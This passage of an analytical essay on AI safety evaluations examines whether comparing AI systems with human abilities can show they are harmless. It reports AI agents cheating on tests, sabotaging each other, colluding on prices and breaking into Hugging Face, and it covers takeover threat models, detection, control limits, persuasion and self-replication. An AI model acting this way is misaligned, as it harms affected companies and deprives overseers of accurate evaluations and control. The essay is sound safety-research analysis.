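In the library example, a thousand copies could each attempt to convert the whole catalogue, and the library would keep the best result. The copies could also divide the work, with some repairing dates while others look for duplicate books. Each copy might work faster than a person and continue through the night. All of them could start from the same instructions and read each other's notes, so they would share goals and information more fully than colleagues usually do.

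People can make more attempts and divide labour by forming a team. A team has more difficulty matching the copies' speed or their shared goals and information, because a new member needs time to learn what the others know and may want something different.

An ordinary program such as the Mirai malware lets one person make a great many attempts, but it repeats the same simple action each time. Copies of an AI system can use judgement in every attempt. Someone who needs a week of thought for each attempt would take about twenty years to make a thousand attempts, while a thousand copies working in parallel at the same speed would take a week.

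### When more attempts help

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a 0.1% chance per attempt and 1,000 attempts, this is about 63%. A thousand copies of an AI system, each only as able as a person, would therefore probably succeed at least once at a task the person would almost certainly fail in a single try.

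However, the attempts may not be independent. If all the copies fail for the same reason, a thousand attempts have the same 0.1% chance of success as one. Many real cases probably lie in between. Suppose success requires a condition shared by every copy, such as a flaw in the target that the model can recognise, and also some luck in the individual attempt. Let s be the probability of the shared condition and r the probability of the luck. One attempt then succeeds with probability s × r, and at least one of a thousand succeeds with probability s × (1 − (1 − r)^1000). A single attempt has the same 0.1% chance in every row below.

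| Chance that the shared condition holds (s) | Chance that an attempt then succeeds (r) | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |

More copies can't raise the chance above s. A success rate for single attempts gives only the product of s and r, so it can't show which row applies. To find out, testers would need to make many attempts on each of many different targets.

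Repeated attempts help even more when a plan has several steps. If a plan has ten steps and each works half the time, the chance that they all work is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If the system can check whether a step has worked and try it up to ten times, each step succeeds about 99.9% of the time, and the whole plan about 99% of the time. This takes about 20 tries on average across all the steps. Restarting the whole plan after every failure would take about 4,700 attempts to reach the same 99%.

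The benefit depends on reliable checks. If the system wrongly accepts one failed attempt in ten, the chance that the whole plan works falls from 99% to about 38%. Programming often allows good checks, since a program that crashes has clearly failed, but checking whether a stranger has believed a lie is much harder.

A patient person can also check and repeat steps, so this advantage comes only partly from having copies. A test that allowed only one attempt at the whole plan would still measure a success rate near zero.

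### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky, who cofounded Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity by outnumbering it. He assumes that AI systems with human-like research and planning abilities coordinate to overthrow humanity, and considers only whether they would succeed.

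Training a model takes far more computation than running it for a while, so whoever trains the first human-level system will already have the hardware to run many copies. Karnofsky used estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra and assumed that such a system would arrive around 2036. On those figures, the computing power used for training could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the workforce of Google or Intel, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and could research how to run more copies on the hardware they had.

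The number of copies depends on how much computation training takes compared with running one copy. Three hundred million copies working for a year add up to about 10^16 seconds of work, so training must take about 10^16 times as much computation as one copy uses in a second. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computation per second, perhaps because it reasons at length before acting, the same hardware would run three million copies, which would still be a very large organisation.

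In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky says the whole case for extreme concern works even if AI never becomes smarter than a human, because AI systems "could be equally capable, and there could be more of them." If he is right, human-level ability does not limit the harm AI systems could cause once there are enough copies.

Karnofsky argues that people could not rely on switching off the servers, because a large population of AI systems would probably find some that people could not shut down, perhaps with help from human allies. He also argues that AI systems belonging to different companies and governments would not keep each other in check if they sided with each other against people.

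Both replies depend on the systems coordinating, but copies of one model don't automatically have the same goal. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. They soon began to sabotage each other's work, locking accounts and planting malicious code. In most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one copy won by force or the conflict never ended. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

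The copies took their goals from their instructions, which conflicted. In another of Anthropic's experiments, copies acted as competing sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit, and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel of communication, the copies still used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. So copies can cooperate easily when their instructions leave them a common interest, and someone planning an attack could give them all the same instructions.

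Karnofsky's conclusion is also much stronger than an opponent of the ceiling argument needs. Defeating humanity might take millions of copies, but a few thousand working for one malicious person might be enough to exceed California's threshold.

### Greenblatt on speed and coordination

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has estimated how much faster AI workers could be once they can do everything needed to run an AI company. In an interview recorded in February 2025, Greenblatt broke the advantage over human staff into four parts:

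- 5 times from running faster
- 3 times from working around the clock
- 2 times from better coordination and sharing of context
- 2 times from switching between stronger and weaker versions of the model as the work requires

Multiplied together, these factors make the AI workers 60 times as fast. The first two apply even to a single copy and multiply to 15, so one copy could do a year of a person's work in about 24 days. The estimate for coordination is more speculative, and it concerns research inside a company, where nobody is trying to stop the workers from talking to each other.

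Greenblatt also told 80,000 Hours that taking over might be possible in principle for AI systems that are "merely fast at human level and super well coordinated". People rarely attempt anything similar because most don't want to, and because a large conspiracy relies on members who may be untrustworthy. AI systems could avoid much of the trust problem by working with copies of themselves, and they might also be more careful and better at computer security. Greenblatt added that they might still fail.

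These estimates describe future systems. In a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI research to be fully automated in about 2030 or 2031. Evaluators can't assume a factor of 60 for today's models. They also can't assume a factor of one, because these models already write code faster than people and don't sleep.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The break-in of July 2026 shows what a large group of current agents can do. Greenblatt and two METR staff members spent six days at OpenAI investigating it, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

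From July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test. Each agent was supposed to work alone. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and while looking for ways to cheat, some discovered that they could leave messages for each other. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Nearly all were copies of one unreleased research model. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

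The group had all four advantages to some degree. Hundreds of agents searched for openings, and only a few had to succeed. One agent made the first two breakthroughs against Hugging Face and another made the third, and the rest quickly used what these two had posted. The second breakthrough let agents read files on Hugging Face's servers, and the third, about eleven hours later, let them run programs there.

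The agents also divided the labour during the attack, with many specialising in one part of it and a few handing out the work. Before the attack, a single agent had sent hundreds of assignments as part of a wider project to cheat on the test. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, nine had received assignments from this agent, directly or through others.

Because the agents shared a goal, some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own scores but help the others. A few arranged for information about the scoring to reach the group after their own runs had ended. A lone agent cannot do this, however capable it is, because it can't learn anything after it has stopped. METR concluded that the group reached several milestones that a similar agent working alone probably could not have reached, even with much more time.

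But the group did not find a general way to fool the scoring during the period METR studied, and METR found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. According to Greenblatt (2026), within four hours the agents had a cheat that would work on any task in the test. They didn't use it with confidence because they believed that OpenAI would also check how they had got their answers. OpenAI ran no such check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around one. Their belief was hard to test because a run ended when the agent submitted its answer.

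Coordination was uneven. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Other agents complained that somebody had overwritten their work. After one agent accidentally posted in another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least one agent still acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

It is also unclear how far the agents drew each other into cheating. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. They may have been unusually willing to join in, so the 700 are a poor guide to what randomly chosen agents would do. For METR's account, the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. They warn that the AI readers made errors and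 may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated.

Even with these reservations, the incident is strong evidence against premise 4. It also shows how a group can undermine premise 2. OpenAI was trying to measure what individual agents could do, but once an agent can use discoveries made by a thousand others, its score no longer measures its own ability.

### How cheating spread in experiments

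Experiments can separate the influence of other agents from an agent's prior inclination to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

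Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna model. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 and let them read a record of their teammates' earlier work, which marked each submission as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. The next agents saw the cheats in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 34% still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came early. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when it showed the cheat as accepted.

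Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When Vaid's planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds.

Claude Opus 5.5, however, never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. On a second problem in the network experiment, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to other kinds of work.

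These experiments measured tendencies, but part of the result also bears on ability. An agent that sees a teammate cheat learns that the faulty test can be passed and how to do it, so one agent's discovery becomes available to the whole team. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an extreme case among agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and the fraudulent proofs spread to the others through a shared library. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

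Vaid concludes that testing agents in isolation misses this kind of behaviour, and recommends that evaluations let agents see each other's graded work. Otherwise, a developer could find a 7% rate of cheating in individual tests and release a system in which nearly every agent cheats once one has cheated successfully.

### When teams do worse

Adding agents can also make results worse. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew something that pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. With most models, groups chose correctly in only 17–36% of cases, because the agents settled on the option that their shared facts favoured, but groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85%.

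Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game together. All the games were bad, and the share of the agents' code changes that made it into the game fell as the group grew, most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Newer models mostly avoided conflicts by leaving each other's files alone. Only Sonnet 5 shared files and still got most of its changes accepted.

Copies also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of the project the same name. In another test, agents competed to submit jobs to a computer with limited capacity. They all flooded it at once, and in one run it accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. People would probably have varied more in what they did, and some might have waited. In the table above, s matters more for copies than for people, because when one copy makes a mistake,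 the others are likely to make it too.

The results were better when the work was easy to divide. Anthropic asked 45 copies of Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in 15 pieces of open-source software, with a forum where they could coordinate. The copies found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Independent copies, each assigned to a particular part of the code, found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens. The group found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half its findings were in places where the independent copies had not been told to look. In the code that both searched, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

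The comparison shows little benefit from coordination itself, beyond the freedom to choose where to search. More copies found more flaws, whether or not they communicated. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so the copies were not all finding the same ones.

An evaluator should be careful about treating the failures as a permanent limit. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) noted that many groups of agents rely on elaborate prompts to cooperate, and predicted that developers would train later models to cooperate. The gap between Mythos 5 and the other models in the group decisions suggests that teamwork can improve quickly. Anthropic expects specialised, coordinated groups to overtake uncoordinated search.

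### Detection and computing power

Large groups are easier to notice than one person, but noticing a group may not stop it from forming again. On July 4, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents were so active that they caused an outage, and the company began a security investigation the next day. It paused some evaluations and erased an earlier message board. It approved a restart on July 7, and by the evening of July 8 agents had set up the board they used for the attack.

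Whether detection helps depends on how fast people respond. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a 1% chance of raising an alarm that ends the whole effort. If the copies make their attempts one after another, the alarm will probably come first, and the chance of success is about 9%. If a thousand copies all act before anybody can respond, the chance of success rises to 63%, so speed makes large numbers of copies more dangerous.

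Computing power is a firmer limit. If a copy costs $10 an hour to run, a thousand copies cost $1.68 million for a week. A company or a state could pay that, but most individuals could not unless the agents earned or stole the money. METR estimates that the AI agents it used to investigate the incident consumed about $400,000 of computing in six days. Only people who controlled the hardware that trained the model, or copies that had taken over that hardware, could run Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies.

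An evaluator could therefore replace premise 4 with a limit on the number of copies, such as a claim that no customer can run more than ten at once. This might work for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but the limit would fail if someone stole the model's weights. Safety would also depend on enforcing the limit rather than on the system's inability, which makes this what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument. OpenAI meant its agents to be isolated from each other, so an evaluator who had treated each one as a single worker would have undercounted by a factor of hundreds.

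### Comparing groups with groups

The ceiling argument could instead compare a group of copies with a team of people, but premise 1 is then very hard to defend when the group is large. Prosecutors charged just six officers over NotPetya, so nobody could safely assume that seven hundred skilled hackers working together couldn't cause a catastrophe.

A small team is a more promising comparison. If five competent people could not cause a certain kind of harm, perhaps five copies of a system no more capable than any of them could not either. But the copies might work faster and share information more completely, so testers would have to compare the two teams on joint tasks rather than rely on individual scores. They would also need to know that nobody could run a much larger number of copies, such as fifty.

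Testers could avoid some of these assumptions by running as many copies as an attacker could afford, with the same means of communication, and measuring what they achieve together. Vaid's networks show that this is practical for short programming problems. For longer work, Anthropic's game experiment suggests that testing ten agents is not a reliable way to predict what eighty would do. There are also far more ways to organise a group than to prompt one agent, so it is harder to argue that testers have found the best one.

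Such a test would give evidence about a stated number of copies with a stated budget, without reference to human performance. It would be more dangerous to run than a test of one agent. OpenAI's evaluation became a group test by accident, and the group broke into another company. Testers would need much stronger isolation, and breaking out of isolation is one of the abilities they would be trying to measure.

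## Persuading and recruiting people

A model can't carry a parcel, sign a lease or unlock a server room, no matter how many copies are running. People can do these things for it, so a system that gets people to act isn't limited to what a computer can do. The reference person can ask for help too, so the ceiling argument still holds if the system is no better at getting it. Evaluators can only find this out by testing persuasion. Without such a test, premise 3 fails, because it requires the tests to cover every ability that matters for causing harm. But the test may show that the system is the better persuader, which would contradict premise 2.

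### Opinions, favours and recruits

Suppose the AI system in the library example can reach one of the librarians by email. It might persuade her that the library should switch off its old catalogue. Agreeing requires nothing of her, and she may have forgotten it by next week. It might get a single favour from her, such as reading out a code from a machine in the back room. That takes a minute, but she can't undo it if she later changes her mind. Or it might recruit her, so that she works for it in the evenings for three months, hides this from her colleagues and carries on when the requests begin to look odd.

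Success at changing someone's opinion is weak evidence of success at getting a favour from them, which is in turn weak evidence of success at recruiting them. A new opinion only has to last until someone asks about it, and willingness to do a favour only has to last until the person has done it. A recruit has to stay committed through second thoughts, awkward questions at home and the fear of losing a job.

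How much influence an attacker needs depends on the harm. The ILOVEYOU worm only had to get people to open an attachment that looked like a love letter. A plan that requires laboratory work or access to a guarded building would probably need at least one recruit.

### Why METR left persuasion out

METR discourages persuasion tasks, which fits its other rules for task writers. Under those rules, a program should score the result, the task should behave the same way on every run, and ideally no human should have to take part. In one of METR's examples, an agent has to persuade someone playing a cybercrime victim to send Bitcoin. Somebody would have to play the victim on every run, so METR suggests instead having the agent build a phishing website that looks like a real cryptocurrency exchange.

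The replacement is much easier to score, but it tests a different skill. An agent could copy the exchange's website perfectly without knowing how to get anyone to visit it, while another might talk a victim into paying without any website. METR did want some tasks involving research for fraudulent messages aimed at particular people, so the gap is only partial. Still, an evaluator who relies on tests like these can claim to have covered programming or hacking, but not every ability that matters.

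The evaluator might reply that persuasion doesn't need its own test if it improves along with the skills already tested. METR takes roughly this view in its guide, where it expects general ability to indicate the level of risk even when tasks don't match particular threats. A system that failed nearly everything else would then probably persuade poorly too. Experiments with human persuaders give some evidence on whether that is true.

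### AI against human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled early studies comparing models with human persuaders. Some models matched or beat the humans and others did worse, and the meta-analysis found that context explained much of the variation.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate topics such as school uniforms for about ten minutes, each against either OpenAI's GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant came to agree more with its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). When GPT-4 lacked them too, the odds were 22% higher, a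 difference that could easily have been chance.

The difference between GPT-4 with and without the personal facts is not statistically significant, according to an *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) that fixed a calculation error in September 2026. The original result had looked like evidence that personal tailoring makes AI persuasive. The human comparison was also fairly weak, because participants argued for whichever side the researchers assigned and received a flat fee of about $3 whether or not they changed anybody's mind.

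*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people who were paid for persuading others. In the main experiment, some of the 1,242 participants took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Most quiz takers chatted with a persuader, who argued for an answer that the researchers had assigned, right or wrong. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose that answer. Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when it was a person. When the assigned answer was wrong, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was more persuasive than people when arguing for wrong answers but not significantly more persuasive overall.

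This result is evidence against using software tests as a substitute for persuasion tests. That version of Claude came out in October 2024, and even in March 2025 the longest time horizon of any model on METR's tasks was about an hour. Claude would therefore have failed most day-long programming projects, yet it was more persuasive than paid members of the public, at least in a short quiz.

Neither experiment used people who were especially good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did, and it is the strongest comparison so far. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders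 shifted these ratings on average, compared with a chat about a non-political subject, and how much further the AI models shifted them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the best tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | £24 an hour; prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
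| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour; a week's notice; prizes up to £1,000 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour; about eight hours of paid research; prizes up to £1,000 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues. The tournament performers and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how they did relative to the AI. In the main analysis of individual results, which covered 275 people, no one did better than the AI average. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person.

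Premise 2 therefore fails for changing opinions by text, even if the reference person is a champion debater. This means the ceiling argument can't show that the models are harmless by comparing them with a harmless debater. The result doesn't make the models dangerous, because a five-point lead on a policy question is far from a catastrophe.

### A tie at human speed

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from writing more. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues brought back 43 of the debaters and let them practise against the AI, study their own transcripts and see what the AI would have written in their place. Estimated separately for each experiment, the AI's lead was 6.0 points before this coaching and 4.1 after it. When the researchers also limited some of the AI models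 to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, those models no longer had a lead over the coached debaters.

The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims correlated closely with how far people's opinions moved. The number of accurate claims correlated less closely, and participants mostly could not tell who was making things up.

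An evaluator could use these results to reach opposite conclusions about premise 2, but the ceiling argument fails either way. If the evaluator makes the comparison fair by giving both sides the same speed and message length, the AI does no better than a coached debater and premise 2 is true. But people using the model don't have to impose those limits, so premise 4, that the system has no advantage one person lacks, would be false. If the evaluator lets the AI write as it normally does, the advantage appears in the scores and premise 2 is false.

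### From opinions to small favours

People often agree with a cause but do nothing about it, so *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) measured what people did. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to get participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Signing required going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive updates. A short conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a chat about something neutral.

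The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures, and the two effects were not significantly correlated. Telling the AI to supply facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing minds but the worst of eight for getting signatures. The models changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, and gained signatures mainly from people who already did. So an evaluator can't use a test of opinion change to judge how well a system gets people to do favours.

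No human persuaders took part in the petition experiments, but there is one good comparison of humans and AI at asking for favours. In the last of the experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence.

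The AI was about three times as effective as professionals at a job they knew well, but the difference was less than 15 pence per person. Many computer attacks depend on favours that seem just as small to the people doing them, such as clicking a link. But a stranger's willingness to give away a small sum they have just received is weak evidence of whether they would risk prison.

### Whether a system could recruit people

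None of these experiments measured recruitment, and it is reasonable to doubt that current systems would be good at it, partly because most of the persuasive effect fades. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

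The participants were also volunteers paid to sit through a conversation, whereas most people can ignore a long message from a stranger. The human persuaders were strangers too, and a friend or longtime colleague might be far more persuasive than any of them.

People can also learn to distrust an AI. In the quiz experiment, Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about a point of that lead with each question. After quiz takers clearly saw through one of its wrong answers, the rate at which they followed Claude's advice fell from 72.6% to 60.5%, with no similar drop for human persuaders.

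This fading offers limited reassurance, because the researchers had Claude argue for the wrong answer about half the time, which gave quiz takers repeated chances to notice that it was misleading them. When it argued for correct answers, their willingness to follow it did not fall significantly. Someone using an AI system to find recruits could have it give honest, useful help for weeks before it asked for anything. Fading might also matter less if the system talked to a person every day, though nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

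The evidence that personal tailoring makes AI more persuasive is weaker than the concern about it would suggest. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people, without human persuaders for comparison. Tailoring the conversation to the participant increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. But the models knew only such things as a participant's age, party and reasons for holding a view. A system that had read someone's messages for a year would have much more information to use.

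Training mattered more. The same researchers had a small open model draft at least twelve replies at each turn and send the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of a much larger OpenAI model. An evaluator who tests only the standard version of a model may therefore underestimate how persuasive an attacker could make it.

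An AI system's ability to keep approaching large numbers of people is the more serious concern. Suppose that one stranger in 100,000 would agree to months of risky help. A person who held twenty conversations a day would need nearly fourteen years to talk to that many people, while a system that held a million conversations would find about ten recruits. The system would only have to find people who were already sympathetic, not convert anyone, and the petition experiments suggest that AI is good at getting sympathetic people to act. However, the search would be hard to hide. If one person in a thousand reported the approach, there would be about a thousand reports.

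Recruitment by text is possible, since fraudsters already get strangers to send them their savings after weeks of messages. We don't know whether AI systems are better at this than people, and researchers can't ethically find out by letting them cause real harm. They could instead compare how well AI systems and experienced human recruiters get people to volunteer at a library every Saturday for three months, but newer models would probably have replaced the tested ones by the end. A system could also get help by offering wages, and people's refusals to volunteer would be weak evidence about whether they would accept paid work.

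### Manipulation in company frameworks

OpenAI once came close to using human persuaders as a threshold. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, it tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, each rated from low to critical. In December 2024, it rated its o1 model medium for persuasion because the model's written arguments were about as persuasive as people's but no more persuasive than those of top human writers. By that reasoning, a model that beat champion debaters might well have been rated higher.

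No such rating followed, because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that the company might now see persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. These measures may reduce harm by controlling what people do with a model, but they don't limit the model's ability to persuade.

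By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", reasonably resulting in additional severe harm. A footnote defines "additional" as compared with a world without generative AI. The threshold therefore concerns uplift, and a model could fall on either side of it whether or not it was more persuasive than a person. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and recommends only moderate security for models that reach it, partly because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself.

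The company's tests don't use human persuaders either. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants either talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, or read one-sided information cards. They then gave their opinions and made small commitments, some of them financial. The paper defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's reasoning, for instance by misrepresenting the facts. The difference between manipulation and honest persuasion matters a lot ethically but less for the ceiling argument, because either can lead a person to take the same action.

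The model's success in one field did not predict its success in another. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that the model was least effective on health. Full coverage would therefore require separate persuasion tests for each field where influence could lead to serious harm. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded, so counting those tactics in transcripts can't replace tests on people.

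Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that the model was more effective than the non-AI baseline, a set of cards, but had not reached the level that would trigger a closer review. An evaluator can't infer an upper limit from this result, because a model that is more effective than a set of cards might be more or less persuasive than a human canvasser.

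## Acquiring money, computing power and accounts

An AI system that can't persuade people to help it may still be able to pay them. Most tests don't show whether it could get the money, because the testers supply all the resources the system uses. In the library example, they gave the system one computer and four hours, so its score doesn't show whether it could have obtained a second computer.

Premise 3 of the ceiling argument requires the tests to cover the ability to get resources too. Testers can add tasks such as earning money or renting a server, but a comparison made at fixed resources may no longer hold once the system has gained more.

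### How a small profit could become many copies

The formal version of the argument treated harm as depending only on scores. Resources can be included by defining H(a, R) as the most harm that an agent with scores a and resources R could do. If a system with scores a and a person with scores p both start a test with resources R₀, the test can support the claim that H(a, R₀) ≤ H(p, R₀). But it can't show that the system will still be capable of no more harm than the person next year, when it may have more resources or get more use out of the same amount.

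Suppose renting a computer to run one copy of a system costs $1,000 a month, and each copy spends everything it earns on running copies the next month. If a copy earns $900 a month, the system stops running once its savings are gone. If it earns $1,100, the number of copies grows by 10% a month, and one copy becomes a thousand in about six years. If it earns $2,000, this takes ten months. Over a one-week test, the earnings of the $900 system and the $1,100 system would differ by less than $50, so testers could easily mistake one for the other.

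Real growth would probably be slower, because the copies would compete for the same customers and someone might notice them. But the example shows why a small difference in earning ability can matter far more than a small difference in a test score.

People can build up resources too, and premise 1 has to allow for that. The reference person might save for years or start a company. However, equal performance on a task can have different consequences. A programmer who rents a second server is still one worker, while an AI system that does the same task equally well may gain a second worker by running another copy of itself.

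### The replication threshold of 2023

Evaluators call this ability autonomous replication and adaptation. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a system's ability to make money, use money or other resources to get more computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and change strategy when something fails, all without human help. The definition doesn't require that the system be able to escape from its developer, because Kinniment and colleagues wanted the threshold to be useful even after the model's weights had leaked or been stolen, when the model would already be outside the developer's control.

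They worked at ARC Evals, now called METR, where a researcher sketched the threshold in more detail the same year. In this sketch, the system starts in an unmonitored data centre with a computer on which it can write and run programs, internet access, a copy of its own weights and supporting software, and a modest amount of money. To reach the threshold, it has to earn more than it costs to run, spend the surplus on computing power, and set up working copies of itself that have roughly the resources it started with. It also needs a plausible way to survive attempts to shut it down.

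Nobody could safely test all of this in the real world, so the researcher made four simplifying assumptions:

- The system only has to go from one copy to a few, and testers assume that it could continue from there.
- It only has to be plausibly resilient to people who try to stop it.
- It only has to cope with about a year's worth of ordinary change, such as a website closing or a few banks tightening their checks. It doesn't have to cope with a new internet that demands proof of being human.
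- Where a real test would be unsafe or impractical, testers assume that circumstances favour the system.

All four assumptions make the threshold easier to reach, which is the safer way to be wrong. For example, a market that supports three copies of a system may not support three thousand, so the first assumption is much more likely to make us overestimate the system's danger than underestimate it.

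### Nearly necessary and borderline tasks

Testing even the simplified threshold is expensive and requires many difficult judgements, so the researcher also drew up two lists of shorter tasks.

The first list contains nearly necessary tasks, which almost any system past the threshold could do. One is to install GPT-J, a small and freely available language model, on a rented server. Another is to find and fix a minor bug in the system's own web-browsing tool. The second list contains borderline tasks, which many but not all systems past the threshold could do. One is to build a website with bookings and payments for a client, based on a freelance job that paid about $2,000. Another is to train a small vision model that can tell whether a noisy picture contains a circle.

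Failing a nearly necessary task is better evidence of a limit than failing one that has alternatives. A system that can't install GPT-J probably couldn't install itself, which is likely to be harder, but a system that can't build the website might still earn money in some other way. The invented figures below show how much this difference matters, assuming a 50% chance before the test that the system is past the threshold.

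| | Nearly necessary task | Borderline task |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a system past the threshold fails | 1% | 40% |
| Chance that a system below the threshold fails | 50% | 95% |
| Chance that the system is past the threshold if it fails | 2% | 30% |
| Chance that the system is past the threshold if it passes | 66% | 92% |

The order is reversed for passes. Few systems below the threshold can complete a borderline task, so completing one is more concerning than completing an easier task.

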